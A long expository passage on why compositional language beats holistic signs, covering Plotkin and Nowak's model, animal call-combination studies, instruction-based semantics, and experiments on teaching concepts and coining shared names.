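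The figure of 75 depends on the approximation that every R is well above 1. That isn't quite true when b = 5,000, and solving the equations exactly gives a crossing at about 70. The table shows the chance that two people can communicate about a particular relevant event when p = 0.05.

| Objects, and actions | Relevant events | Both know the sign | Both know the noun and verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 92% | 73% |
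| 50 | 125 | 56% | 41% |
| 70 | 245 | 26% | 26% |
| 90 | 405 | 4% | 15% |
| 100 | 500 | 0% | 11% |

With 50 objects and 50 actions, the grammatical code has only 100 words to learn, while the code with a separate sign for each event has 125 signs, but the grammatical code still does worse. Listeners need two words to understand each message, and learners pick up only one word at a time. Grammar overtakes signs at about 245 events, when the population could still keep a sign for every event. In the model, sentences win once each sign comes up so rarely in conversation that few people know it. This happens before the point in the informal argument, where sentences win because a list can't cover everything.

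When the wardens had 100 objects that each went with a single action, every noun occurred in one relevant event. Grammar does worse by this measure whenever events follow that pattern, however many objects there are. If every pairing of object and action is relevant, four objects and four actions are enough for grammar to do better.

### Testing the premises of the model

The ceiling of 500 rests on the assumption that all signs are equally common. In real languages, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on, a pattern known as *Zipf's law*. Plotkin and Nowak show that the maximum number of words n then satisfies n(0.577 + ln n) = bq. With the same b and q, the ceiling falls to about 97 signs. To maintain a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each person would need about a million learning events.

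Applying the same law separately to nouns and verbs leaves about 45 of each, which make some 2,000 sentences. The maximum with grammar is then about 20 times the maximum with the list, instead of 80 times. Plotkin and Nowak derive the threshold only for equal frequencies, an assumption they call "somewhat rough".

Unequal frequencies also suggest a mixture of the two codes, which the model doesn't consider. Signs might well be better for common events, and sentences for rare ones. A sign for an event that makes up 2% of conversation has an R of 10, so 90% of people will know it. A sign for an event that makes up one message in 10,000 has an R of 0.05 and will disappear, even though the noun and verb for that event may both be common words. Plotkin and Nowak mention that grammar makes it possible to send messages about "extremely rare but important events".

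The threshold also depends on how people learn. If they could learn the noun and the verb from the same sentence, each word would get twice as much practice and the threshold would fall by roughly half. If nouns and verbs were much harder to memorise than signs, the threshold would rise. Plotkin and Nowak expect only a slight difference, but if q_s were 0.02 instead of 0.08, n would have to exceed 300.

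A more basic assumption is that speakers and listeners already divide events into objects and actions in the same way. A learner in the model who hears a new noun can tell that it refers to the animal and not to what the animal is doing. The composition function is there from the start, and its only drawback is the difference between q and q_s. Plotkin and Nowak think it likely that many animals understand the world in terms of such parts without having a language that reflects it. That may be right, but the model still explains only why people with these concepts would benefit from words for them, and not how they came to have the concepts or the composition function.

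The model also compares two populations, each of which already shares one kind of code, without describing how one becomes the other. The first person to use separate nouns and verbs among people who know only whole-event signs gains nothing if nobody understands him. Natural selection may also not be the only force involved. In some laboratory experiments and simulations, codes become more compositional simply because learners pass them on to other learners. Plotkin and Nowak themselves suggest that evolution may at times have favoured ambiguous or needlessly complex language, because speakers wanted only a few chosen listeners to understand them or because skill with words raised their standing.

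### What other animals do

Plotkin and Nowak conclude that other species probably lack grammar because they have too few relevant things to communicate about. Scott-Phillips and Blythe (2013), in *Why is combinatorial communication rare in the natural world*, reply that the animal data don't fit. Some species, they say, have many more signals than the threshold but don't combine them, as with the gestures of non-human primates. Putty-nosed monkeys combine signals despite having fewer than the threshold. These monkeys call "pyow" for leopards and "hack" for eagles, and when one calls "pyow-hack" the group tends to move to a new place.

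These examples are weaker evidence against the model than they look. The threshold depends on how many relevant events each part would recur in, which a count of signals doesn't reveal. A species could have a hundred gestures for a hundred unrelated purposes. Scott-Phillips and Blythe also cite experiments suggesting that the monkeys treat "pyow-hack" as an idiom, whose meaning doesn't come from "leopard" and "eagle". If so, it is a holistic sign built from two familiar sounds, and the model's threshold applies only to signals whose parts keep their meanings. But this reply also shows that the prediction is hard to test, because almost any repertoire is compatible with it unless someone can measure p for the species.

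Scott-Phillips and Blythe's own explanation starts a step earlier, with animals that don't yet react to each other's signals at all. A new simple signal can grow out of almost any behaviour that happens to be informative. Territorial marking, for example, probably began with animals that urinated from fear at the edge of familiar ground. A new combined signal can arise this way only if two existing signals occur together in circumstances where the pair conveys something that neither does alone. We have no particular reason to expect that to happen often, so combined signals should be rare whatever their advantages.

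People can get round this, they argue, because human listeners work out what a speaker intends. They describe a deaf child, Karen, whose hearing parents had not taught her a sign language. She already pointed at things, and twisted her hands to mean "open". One day she pointed at a jar of soap bubbles and made the twist without pausing, to ask an adult to open the jar. The combination worked the first time, with no history of selection. It is less certain that only people have this ability. Crockford, Wittig and Girard‐Buttoz (2026), in *Utterance evolution*, a review of animal call combinations, observe that nobody has yet tested other animals for this kind of openly intended communication.

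Crockford and colleagues also report that call combinations are more widespread than researchers used to think, though in most species they are few, only two calls long and known mainly from alarms. Chimpanzees are an exception, since about a third of adults' utterances combine calls. *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion* (Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) starts from two conditions in the model of Nowak and colleagues: the same units recur in many combinations, and there are many more messages than units. Earlier research had shown that chimpanzees combine 12 main call types into hundreds of sequences and use most of the calls in many different sequences, which fits the first condition well. The new study tested whether chimpanzees expand meaning in several ways by combining calls.

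The researchers recorded 3,589 single calls and 734 two-call combinations from 53 wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast, and noted which of 22 kinds of event was going on, such as feeding, resting or greeting. For 16 different combinations, they compared the events when the two calls were combined with the events when each call was used alone. Some combinations seemed to add the two meanings together, in some one call modified the other, and some had a new meaning. Changing the order of the calls could also change the meaning. According to Crockford and colleagues, 11 of the 16 combinations showed a clear shift in meaning.

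The evidence for a general rule is weaker. Klinedinst points out that only one combination clearly adds meanings and only one clearly modifies them, while several others fit more than one pattern. Without a rule that works across combinations, a chimpanzee may just know the meaning of each one as an idiom, and there are only 16 to remember.

Playing recordings to animals gives more direct evidence of what listeners understand. *Call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees who meet a snake combine a call for possible threats with one that recruits others. Chimpanzees who heard a recording of the combination looked towards the sound for longer than when they heard either call alone. Klinedinst notes that cases like this may be "trivially" compositional, meaning the listener only needs to add "danger" to "come here". Adding meanings still lets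 an animal reuse its signals, but it can't distinguish who chased whom, as word order does in English.

In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) claimed to have found something closer to human language. They concluded that every type of bonobo call occurs in at least one compositional combination, and that in three combinations one call modifies the meaning of the other. In one of their examples, bonobos combine a "peep" (roughly "I would like to…") with a "whistle" (roughly "let's stay together") in socially sensitive situations.

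The statistics behind this are in dispute. Berthet and colleagues used 735 observations, each with up to 336 features of the circumstances, to map the calls so that those from similar circumstances lie close together. Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, put random data through the same procedure. It gave at least one significant result in 34.5% of runs, and in 84.3% when the random data had the same gaps as the original data. They also tested the real data by shuffling the call labels, and about 26% of the shuffled versions separated the call types at least as well as the true labels did.

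Wartel and colleagues conclude that the study provides no statistically significant evidence of compositionality, but that doesn't show that bonobos lack it. Each combination had only 5 to 18 observations, and the shuffling test was run on all the call types together, including single calls. If the test can't detect differences in meaning even across all these calls, it may be too weak to detect what a combination adds.

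None of these ape studies tests the argument from limited learning very directly, because primates' calls are thought to be largely inherited. An animal born with 12 calls may gain from combining them even if it could easily have remembered 50, because it has no others. Inheritance also makes it hard to tell whether an animal that responds correctly to a combination it has never heard is using a rule or has inherited a response to the whole combination.

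An experiment with Japanese tits shows how hard it is to tell these apart. The birds combine an alert call and a recruitment call when they mob a predator. Researchers replaced the recruitment call with that of the willow tit, a related species that lives alongside them, and the Japanese tits responded much as they do to their own combination. They had presumably learned the willow tit's call and seemed to be applying a rule to a new case, as a person does with "bad mopper". But Klinedinst points out that European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of black-capped chickadees, which live on another continent, so birds may recognise some foreign calls without learning them. He suggests repeating the experiment with Japanese tits that have never lived near willow tits. If they ignore the mixed call, that would support the view that the other birds had learned the willow tit's call and combined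 it by rule.

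## Sentences as instructions that a listener carries out

Someone who hears "bad mopper" for the first time has no stored meaning for it, so she has to build one. The sounds of "the zebra is asleep behind the tree" give no information about what a zebra looks like, although people often talk as if speakers put ideas into words and listeners took them out again. The sentence can instead be thought of as an instruction, like a recipe. A bread recipe tells a cook what to do with flour she already has, so two cooks with different flour will bake different loaves. In the same way, a warden who has watched zebras for twenty years will get a richer idea from the sentence than a warden who has only seen a photograph.

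If a sentence is an instruction, the listener builds the idea mostly from her own concepts, and she will get the right idea only if those concepts are suitably like the speaker's. This affects what counts as shared vocabulary. The earlier comparisons of codes counted entries in a lexicon, as if both wardens had the same concept behind each entry.

### Fetching concepts and joining them

The philosopher Paul Pietroski, in *Minimal Semantic Instructions*, and several related papers, has worked out a detailed version of this view. For him, a word is an instruction to fetch a concept from a certain address in memory, and a phrase is an instruction to combine the concepts that its parts yield. One way to spell out "brown cow" is:

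1. Fetch a concept that applies to cows.
2. Fetch a concept that applies to brown things.
3. Join them into a concept that applies to whatever both of them apply to.

Pietroski, in *Language and Conceptual Reanalysis*, takes phrases like "cow which sneezed" as his model. "Which sneezed" is an instruction to build a concept that applies to whatever sneezed. The listener joins that concept to her concept of a cow, and the result applies to anything that is a cow and sneezed.

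"Chase cows" is harder. Simply joining the two concepts would give a concept of things that are both chases and cows, and there are no such things. Many semanticists would say that the listener combines these concepts in a different way. Chasing is a relation with two open slots, one for the chaser and one for the chased, and other concepts fill the slots. Pietroski would rather keep the number of operations small, so he changes what the verb fetches. "Chase" fetches a concept of a kind of event. Because "cows" is the object of the verb, the listener also brings in a concept that relates an event to whatever it is done to, which linguists call its *patient*. She can then build

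CHASE(e) & ∃X[PATIENT(e, X) & COW(X) & PLURAL(X)].

This applies to an event e if e is a chase and there are some things X, more than one, that are its patients and are cows. The listener still joins the pieces with "and", but she also needs the concept of a patient and the step written ∃X, which means "there are some things X". With a matching concept for the one who does the chasing, she can tell "Aggie chased Bessie" from "Bessie chased Aggie". A chimpanzee that only adds "danger" to "come here" cannot make this distinction.

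On this account, children learning words make new concepts rather than just attaching labels to ones they already have. A child may start with a concept of kicking that relates a kicker to the thing kicked. Pietroski argues in *Concepts, Meanings and Truth* that when she learns the word "kick", she uses this concept to make a new one, which applies to events and can be joined to other concepts. Even a name like "Bessie" becomes an instruction to fetch something like the concept "thing called Bessie". These new concepts all have the same form, so they combine freely, but Pietroski thinks they fit the world less well than the concepts the child started with.

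After carrying out a sentence's instructions, a listener often has to make the concepts more precise and add what is missing before she has a thought that could be true or false. The word "book", for example, can lead to a concept of objects that sit on shelves or to a concept of what authors write, which can be in many places at once. Pietroski compares this to an instruction to fetch a rabbit from a room with several rabbits. Whichever rabbit one fetches will be male or female, but it makes no sense to ask what sex the instruction is. He thinks that asking whether words are true of things may be a similar mistake. These claims about truth are controversial, but one can accept the instruction view without them, since Pietroski allows that it is compatible with theories that explain meaning in terms of truth.

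Calling a sentence an instruction is also a stronger claim than saying that its meaning is a function of its parts, because different procedures can compute the same function. For example, one procedure subtracts 1 from a number and ignores any minus sign. Another squares the number, subtracts twice the number, adds 1 and takes the positive square root. Both turn 5 into 4, and they agree for every whole number, but a mind might be able to carry out only one of them. Pietroski wants to know which steps people actually take, but a list of sentences with their meanings can't reveal that. He also points out that English speakers understand the ungrammatical "The child seems sleeping" to mean that the child seems to be sleeping, not that the child seems sleepy. This would be odd if knowing English were knowing a set of correct sentences, but a procedure can give a result even when the input is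 slightly wrong.

Nobody is aware of fetching or joining anything. Pietroski says something better must eventually replace the metaphor, perhaps a comparison with how computers translate and run programs.

### Rebuilding, programming and imagining

Pietroski concentrates on the listener. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, also describes the speaker, in the section *Verbal Expression* of *The Society of Mind*. In his example, Mary has a structure in her mind, p, and wants Jack to have one like it. She builds a second version, q, in her own mind, one step at a time. She expresses each kind of step in its own form of words, and when Jack hears those words he takes a similar step.

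Mary keeps comparing q with p and works on whatever difference she notices. If p is about a journey and includes a starting point that q lacks, she says "from" and then describes the starting point. One word is enough if the starting point is Boston, but if it is something complicated, she has to interrupt herself and build that first, signaling the interruption with words like "who" and "which". She stops when she can find no more differences that matter to her.

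This procedure can fail because Mary can't see what Jack has built, so she compares her original with her own copy instead. If "Boston" calls up the wrong city in Jack's mind, p and q will still match and Mary will stop talking. Minsky's account requires Jack to have learned the same verbal techniques as Mary, but nothing guarantees that the words have the same effects in him. Another section of the book, *Polynemes*, extends the problem to a single mind. The signal for "apple" goes to many parts of the mind, including ones that deal with colour, shape and size, and each must learn its own response to it.

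Lupyan and Bergen (2015), in *How Language Programs the Mind*, compare language with programming, using the example of a school in southern Thailand where trainers teach macaques to pick coconuts. The trainers first coax a monkey into touching a coconut, then reward it for starting to spin one, and continue step by step for months. A well-trained monkey can pick up to 1,500 coconuts a day. A person would be much worse at climbing the trees, but would know what to do within seconds of being told. Lupyan and Bergen say that people become "programmable" in this way at around age two.

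They also describe a task in which people press one button if two pictures are the same and another if they differ. Adults find it trivial when someone explains the rule, but many never discover it by trial and error. These adults already have the concepts "same" and "different", so most of the difficulty is working out which of their concepts to use, which the instruction specifies.

The linguist Daniel Dor argues in *The instruction of imagination* (2015) that language differs from other systems of communication because it lets a speaker guide a listener in imagining something she isn't experiencing, while the others work on the senses. In an essay, *The Birth of Human Imagination out of the Spirit of Language*, he says that bee dances may be an exception. This contrast fits the example of the sleeping zebra if the listener is at home, but language also guides the senses. Lupyan and Bergen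 give the example of two friends looking for Bill in a crowd. When one says that Bill is wearing a red hat, the other starts to look for different things and is more likely to see him.

These writers disagree about what speaker and listener must share. Pietroski gives most importance to a small set of ways to combine concepts, which he thinks is part of human biology. People's concepts, and even their procedures, may differ somewhat as long as they can communicate well enough. He doesn't think language is primarily a tool for communication, since concepts that combine freely would be useful even to someone who never spoke. In Minsky's account, speakers share techniques that take many years to learn. For Dor, the shared material is social. According to a summary of *The Instruction of Imagination*, people pick out points where their experiences agree, mark them with signs, and settle on norms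 for using those signs.

Lupyan and Bergen go furthest, arguing that human biology and a common environment allow many different sets of concepts, and that people end up with similar ones partly because they learn the same words. A child learning the colour words of her language, for example, has to practise the distinctions that other speakers make. If so, acquiring a shared vocabulary means acquiring concepts as well as words, though learners acquire both at once. On Pietroski's view, people need to learn little of the composition function but still have to reformat their concepts.

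Lupyan and Bergen reject the theory that people think in an abstract language, sometimes called Mentalese, which words merely activate. They think words act directly on the mental states that people use to perceive and move. In one experiment, people recognised a picture of a dog faster after hearing "dog" than after hearing a bark. Names also worked better than sounds for invented musical instruments, even though people had learned both to a set standard, so familiarity can't explain the difference. Lupyan and Bergen suggest that a bark comes from one particular dog, while "dog" calls up what is typical of dogs in general. This is good evidence that words are especially suited to calling up general concepts. It is weaker evidence about the format of those concepts, because a word in Mentalese could also bring visual details with it. Their other evidence about format includes experiments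 in which interfering with perception or movement made related words harder to understand.

### When the instruction doesn't settle the result

In *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide* (2023), the linguist Robyn Carston analyses the sentence "I owe so much to my aunty Jane – she was my real mother." A listener who fetched her ordinary concept of a mother would conclude that Jane gave birth to the speaker, which an aunt normally hasn't done. Instead, the mention of owing Jane so much reminds the listener of the love and care people expect from a mother, and she forms a temporary concept that fits the remark. This concept is broader than the ordinary one because it includes women who are nobody's parent, and narrower because it leaves out neglectful mothers.

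In this case the speaker could rely on a sense of "mother" that many people have already stored, but Carston gives an example where that is impossible. Mrs Hansen wants her children to stay cheerful whatever happens. She tells her moody son Billy that the boy next door, Joey Wilson, "is more of a Hansen than you are". No dictionary has this sense of "Hansen", but Billy understands it because he knows what his mother expects of the family.

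Ordinary phrases can depend on unspoken comparisons too. No ant is big in the way a cow is, so a listener who joined "ant" to a fixed concept of big things would get a concept that applies to nothing. Pietroski answers that a big ant is an ant and big for an ant, so the listener has to supply a standard of comparison.

Carston works in relevance theory, which holds that a speaker's words seldom if ever fully encode what she means, and that a sentence is more like evidence of what she has in mind. This seriously challenges the idea that listeners simply follow instructions, but Pietroski can accept most of it. He already says that the concepts a sentence yields may need further work, and Carston describes how people do some of that work. Both disagree more with anyone who thinks the sentence alone determines the idea than with each other.

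Idioms cause a different problem, because carrying out the instruction gives the wrong result. Someone who builds the meaning of "pull strings" from its parts will imagine a person tugging at string. Carston discusses single words with the same problem. The parts of "transmission" give the process of transmitting something, but a mechanic uses the word to mean a gearbox. Carston thinks listeners first guess such senses on particular occasions. If people keep using a new sense, they store it with the word, and later speakers can retrieve it directly.

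The instruction view has to allow some whole phrases to fetch a single concept, and each such phrase adds an entry to the lexicon. It is less clear how to handle "pull legal strings", because if "pull strings" fetches a single concept, "legal" has no separate concept to modify. Alternatively, "strings" could have a special sense, roughly "connections", when it follows "pull". The listener could then join concepts as usual, but would have to know that "strings" has this sense only with certain words.

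### When the listener lacks the parts

Lupyan and Bergen report that people who have been blind from birth judge which colours are similar in almost the same way as sighted people. They can say that the sky is usually blue, and that purple is closer to blue than to green. They have learned all of this from how other people talk.

A description can therefore convey how colours relate to one another and to things in the world, but it can't give the listener the experience of seeing blue. Lupyan and Bergen agree that her concept is certainly different from a sighted person's. Whether the communication has succeeded depends on what she needs the concept for. She can follow a conversation about matching curtains, but she can't pick out the red berries by looking. The example also creates some difficulty for their claim that words work by acting on perceptual states, because she seems to have knowledge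 that people normally get through their eyes, without any visual experience of colour.

A blind listener knows that she is missing something. It is worse when a listener lacks some of the concepts a sentence relies on and doesn't realise it. The writer Duncan Sabien coined the word "sazen" for phrases that cause this. A sazen summarises a concept accurately, but not well enough to teach it to someone who lacks it or to distinguish it from similar concepts. People who already have the concept recognise it as correct. Everyone else either fails to understand it or, more dangerously, fills the gaps with the wrong ideas.

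Sabien's partner, Logan Strohl, teaches a practice called naturalism and summarises it as "knowing the territory takes direct and patient observation". The sentence is easy to understand, but Strohl thought that people who heard only a brief description would get the wrong idea, and so wrote about 14,000 words to explain those eight. Sabien thinks that readers of the longer explanation will probably still be misled, though less badly.

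Sabien gives more practical examples too. A student's page of notes for a biochemistry quiz works well for her, but it would have taught her very little if the professor had handed it out at the start of the course. Sabien prepares himself for a backflip with the instructions to jump as high as possible, throw both hands straight up, and bring the knees up to the hands in a tuck. These words do describe a backflip, but they also describe many other movements, some of which could kill a beginner.

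Mary's procedure in Minsky's account explains why speakers produce sentences like these. She checks whether her words rebuild the idea in her own mind, where they can call up years of experience, so a sazen passes easily. To check whether the words would work for Jack, she would have to imagine following them with only his concepts, which is difficult because people forget what it was like not to know something.

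Sabien considers whether "lossy compression" already describes a sazen. A blurred photograph of a face loses detail, but someone who has seen it usually won't be surprised by the sharp version, whereas someone who has heard only a sazen may be very surprised by the thing it describes. That seems right about how listeners react, but a sazen can also be seen as very good compression for people who share enough background. The message is tiny, but understanding it takes an enormous shared vocabulary, and the speaker has overlooked that requirement.

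None of this means that some ideas are impossible to put into words. Sabien thinks that, with enough effort, people could accurately describe a drug experience to someone who has never taken the drug. A reader who commented on his essay was less optimistic. He had come across descriptions of certain meditation experiences and thought he understood them, but later found out that he hadn't.

### Do two people ever have the same concept?

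Sabien's readers lack a concept that the speaker has. One could object that every listener is in this position to some extent, because no two people have had the same experiences. Kabbach and Herbelot (2022), in *Language without shared meaning*, hold that the contents of minds are private and subjective, and that a theory of language shouldn't assume that speakers share meanings. They think language serves to coordinate minds, not to communicate ideas between them, and that people negotiate how to use words when they talk. They also think that differences between minds can be an evolutionary advantage.

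The usual reply is that the concepts need only be similar enough. Simpson (2024), for example, defends a "content similarity view of communication". Two wardens may draw the line between red and orange in slightly different places and still pick the same ripe berries. The difference would matter only if they had to sort paint samples.

This reply is plausible, but it needs to explain which similarities matter. The case for sentences depends on listeners getting the right idea from new combinations, and two concepts that match in every familiar use might differ in a new one. Someone could use "mother" for years without discovering that her friend would never apply it to an aunt. If Kabbach and Herbelot are right that people agree only on use, it isn't obvious why such mismatches wouldn't happen all the time. In practice they seem fairly rare with words like "zebra" and much more common with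 words like "naturalism".

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, ask when one mind can be sure that another has a matching concept. They imagine two reasoners who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain it with different ideas. Suppose both have studied two large herds of zebras. The first reasoner has an idea that accounts for everything the herds have in common, so once he has it, he learns nothing more about one herd by looking at the other. The second has an idea that she could work out from either herd alone. Her idea must be recoverable from his, because anything one can learn from either herd alone is something the herds have in common, and his idea accounts for all of that. If the same conditions hold with the roles reversed, each reasoner can translate the other's idea.

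This suggests why people agree so well about zebras. An observer will learn much the same things about the species from almost any group of zebras, so it hardly matters that two people have seen different ones. The argument assumes that both sides already make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply to a blind person and a sighted person talking about colour. It also doesn't help much when a concept depends on one unusual set of experiences, as Strohl's idea of naturalism does.

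### Teaching a concept in words

Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, measured how much of a concept one person learns when another explains it. They recruited 224 people online and paired them as teacher and student, then excluded 11 pairs. The pairs played five rounds, each about an invented species of flower, bug, bird, fish or tree.

In each round, the teacher clicked on 50 pictures of creatures to find out which ones belonged to a species defined by a hidden rule. Some rules used a single feature, such as having no wings, and others combined features with "and" or "or", such as purple petals or thorns. There were 50 rules in all. The teacher explained the species to the student in an online chat, in whatever words they liked. The two then separately picked out the members of the species from 50 new pictures, without access to the chat. Each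 got a bonus that depended on both their scores, so teachers had a reason to explain well.

Students saw no labelled examples, yet they were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than teachers (95% interval 2.7 to 8.2). When teachers did badly on a concept, their students usually did too.

The researchers also checked whether students had acquired their own teacher's version of the concept. Students and their teachers gave different answers for an average of 11.1 of the 50 test pictures, compared with 13.5 when the researchers matched students with other people's teachers for the same concept and 19.9 when they matched them with teachers at random. So students picked up some of their own teacher's particular mistakes, but they still disagreed with their teacher on more than a fifth of the pictures. Two people can be almost equally accurate and disagree quite often if they make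 mistakes on different pictures. Pairs agreed more closely on concepts that teachers had learned well.

Learning from language also seemed faster. Teachers spent an average of 57 seconds longer studying the examples than the pairs spent communicating. Chopra and colleagues warn that this may be due to the design, because teachers had to click on every picture whether or not they needed it. They also measured communication from when someone started typing a message to when they sent it, which leaves out time spent just reading and thinking. The student saves time only because the teacher has already studied the examples. For a pair who both start from nothing, explaining takes extra time, although if a teacher had a hundred students, her own study would add very little time per student.

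Between 45% and 56% of relevant messages, depending on the type of rule, were general statements, such as "they have saber teeth" or "all morseths have long whiskers". Most teachers didn't describe the individual creatures they had seen, and one general statement can replace many such examples. But few conversations can have consisted of a single instruction, since teachers sent 1,012 unprompted messages about the concepts and the pairs then exchanged another 1,751 relevant ones. Unlike Minsky's Mary, these teachers could learn something about what the student had built.

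The experiment was a favourable test for sentences because the rules were simple and the students already knew what wings, petals and whiskers were. They only had to combine familiar concepts in new ways. Sumers and colleagues (2023) cite research showing that young children tend to teach by demonstration, while older children and adults tend to use language. Chopra and colleagues didn't compare explaining with demonstrating, so we can't tell from their results which would have worked better.

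When students did much worse than their teachers, it was usually because a few teachers described things strangely. One said that the bugs without wings were "like a worm" with a straightened body. Another, who had to explain that a flower belonged to the species if it had purple petals or thorns, told the student to look for "sharp edge branches and some tails". Most other teachers used the words "wings" and "thorns".

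## When a new word is better than a phrase

The students in that experiment learned about invented species with names like "morseth". Once a student had understood the explanation, the pair could have said "morseth" instead of repeating the description. Replacing a phrase with a single new word is called *lexicalisation*. It makes messages shorter but gives both sides another word to learn, so it is worth doing only if they will use the word often enough to justify the teaching it takes.

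### The break-even rule

Suppose that a phrase has k words and that a speaker needs it n times. The phrase costs her kn words in all. If she coins a word instead, she spends D words explaining it and then one word for each use, which makes D + n. In terms of the two-part cost, D is added to the shared vocabulary cost and n(k − 1) comes off the length of the messages. The new word is better if

D + n < kn, which means n > D/(k − 1).

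The wardens might often need to say "young male zebra without a herd", which is six words long. One of them proposes "rover" instead, and takes 40 words to explain what it covers and give an example. Each use of "rover" then saves five words, so the new word breaks even after 40/5 = 8 uses, when both methods have taken 48 words. After 100 uses, it has saved 460 words.

A new word saves little when it replaces a short phrase. If the phrase had only two words, the new word would have to be used 40 times to save as many words as the same explanation takes. In *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis*, the blogger tsvibt (2023) argues that people should coin words more often and more deliberately, but still advises them to look for a short phrase first. The essay also mentions a failed attempt to name the powers of ten with exponents from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.1, which turned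 five billion into "sproyp". This saves one word per use, and tsvibt never used the names.

The rule counts every word as the same length, but only so many short words are possible. tsvibt lists both "short" and "long" among the qualities of a good word, because a short word is easy to say but takes up a form that might be better saved for a more common idea.

### More listeners, and listeners who forget

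If a warden teaches "rover" to 20 colleagues one at a time, he uses 800 words, or 40 per colleague. If he then talks to each of them separately, each conversation saves five words, so he needs an average of eight uses per colleague to make up for the teaching, however many colleagues he has. But if he only addresses them all together by radio, each broadcast saves five words in total, so he needs 160 broadcasts.

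He could also explain the word to everyone in a single broadcast and talk to them separately afterwards. Each use saves five words, so he makes up for the 40-word explanation after eight conversations, before most of his colleagues have heard him use the word. But each colleague has also listened to all 40 words, and saves only five each time he uses the word with them. A new word can therefore save the speaker effort while taking more effort from his listeners than it saves them. Much the same is true of a writer with many readers.

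Forgetting can remove the advantage altogether. Suppose that at each use after the first, there is a probability f that the listener has forgotten the word and needs the whole explanation again. An average use then costs 1 + fD words, and the break-even point becomes

n = D(1 − f)/(k − 1 − fD).

With f = 5%, the wardens need about 13 uses instead of eight, and with f = 10% they need 36. At 12.5%, the repeated explanations cancel out everything the word saves, so coining it is never worthwhile. This is somewhat too pessimistic, since a brief reminder is often enough. But a rare word has fewer uses to make up for the first explanation, and more of those uses require another one, because people are more likely to forget words they rarely hear. Even the person who coined a word can forget it. tsvibt points out that programmers who return to their own code after some months have to learn its names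 again like newcomers.

### Words made from familiar parts

Speakers can make a new word easier to teach by building it from parts that the listener knows. English speakers made "computer" by adding an ending to "compute", while the Chinese word means "electric brain" and the Finnish one "knowledge machine". A listener couldn't work out exactly what a computer is from any of these words, but she could guess more from them than from an arbitrary sound.

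Yang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Communication Shapes Morphological Composition*, tested whether English compounds and words with affixes balance how easily a listener can recover the meaning against how much effort the parts take to produce. They collected 4,323 such words that first appeared between 1820 and 2019. For each word, they generated alternative combinations from the parts available at the time, and they trained models to pick out the real word.

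Neither effort nor meaning was enough alone to predict which word English speakers adopted. A model based only on effort produced "ed" plus "ing" for "saucepan", and one based only on meaning ranked "cynic-cynic" above "cynicism". On 864 words kept out of training, with up to 1,024 candidates for each, the best model that combined the two scores ranked the real word in the top ten 12.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for meaning alone, so adding effort helped little. A more flexible model given the same information did clearly better, which suggests that the choice involves more than a simple balance between the two scores.

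### Names for towers

In *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) studied how people move from descriptions to names within a single session. They recruited 98 people online and paired them. One person in each pair, the Architect, saw a picture of two block towers side by side. The other, the Builder, had an empty grid and tried to rebuild the towers from the Architect's written instructions.

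Each tower consisted of four domino-shaped blocks, two upright and two flat. There were only three different towers, which could be paired in three ways, and each pair came up once in each of four rounds. Each tower therefore appeared eight times over 12 trials. The Architect could send messages of up to 100 characters and watch the Builder place the blocks, but the Builder couldn't write back. After each trial, both saw how the result differed from the target.

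Builders did well from the start, with an average score of 0.876 out of 1 (about one block out of place), and they improved over the four rounds. Architects used about 11 fewer words per trial with each further round. They cut more than filler, as words like "block" and "horizontal" became rarer while "shape" and "C" became more common. Two annotators marked what each expression referred to and found a shift from single blocks to whole towers.

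These Architects needed few extra words to define their names. The Builder needed block-by-block instructions the first time anyway, and after following them she knew what "the C shape" was. The name also came from familiar words. A separate 40-word definition would hardly have been worthwhile, since each tower appeared only eight times. The study doesn't show exactly how much the names shortened the instructions, because people may also have become more concise through practice, and some Architects referred back to earlier trials.

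Different pairs settled on increasingly different expressions as the session went on, so an Architect who changed partners might have had to start again. In simulations reported in *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020), a speaker shortens her descriptions with one partner, returns to longer ones when she first meets a new partner, and opens with the short label only after several partners have understood it. *From partners to populations* (2021) develops this into a fuller account, in which people keep separate expectations about what each partner means by a word and use them to form a general expectation about what strangers will mean by it.

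### A model of how shared names arise

McCarthy and colleagues explain their results with a model that first decides which sequences of actions to store as units, and then whether to mention them. It starts with a small library ℒ of commands for placing a flat or upright block and moving left or right. After each trial, it considers adding sequences of commands to the library as single entries. Taking logarithms of their formula, the best library is the one that minimises

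w × size(ℒ) + MDL(T₁ | ℒ) + … + MDL(T_N | ℒ).

Here size(ℒ) is the number of entries, MDL(Tₙ | ℒ) is the length of the shortest program that builds the n-th scene, and w is the penalty for each entry. This is a version of the two-part description length. If w is zero, the model stores every scene whole, and if w is very large, it never stores anything new. At a wide range of values in between, the model eventually stored whole towers, although a high w delayed this considerably.

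The simulated Architect then chooses between a long program in basic commands and a short one that uses stored units. At first it is unsure which unit the Builder will connect with a new name, but it learns from the Builder's actions. A parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the Architect gives to brevity relative to being understood. At β = 0, the Architect kept to block-by-block instructions. Above 0.5, it had replaced nearly all of these with shorter ones by the third round, even though this led to more mistakes. A value of 0.3 matched people best.

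The model always stored parts of towers, such as two blocks that the "L" and the "C" have in common, before whole towers, but people rarely named such parts. McCarthy and colleagues don't know whether people failed to notice these parts or just didn't find them worth mentioning. The model also assumes that both partners acquire the same units at the same rate, so it explains how they agree on a name for something both can already think of as a unit, but not how one person gives the other a new concept.

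Thomas, Silvi and colleagues (2024), in *PACE*, removed this assumption by using a Builder that had to learn each new unit through practice. The two agents, both computer programs, built scenes from 31 shapes. The average instruction shortened from about ten steps to 4.9. When the researchers made the Architect always choose the shortest instruction, instructions became even shorter, but accuracy dropped sharply with each new name and eventually stopped recovering.

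Whether the agents kept a name depended largely on how common its shape was. They kept a name for two stacked upright blocks but dropped one for a sideways H, which was less than a twentieth as common. As the vocabulary grew, new names became harder to establish, and eventually the agents stopped adding them. The Architect's network could send only 30 different signals, so the vocabulary could not have grown indefinitely anyway.

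### Putting the saving in the rules

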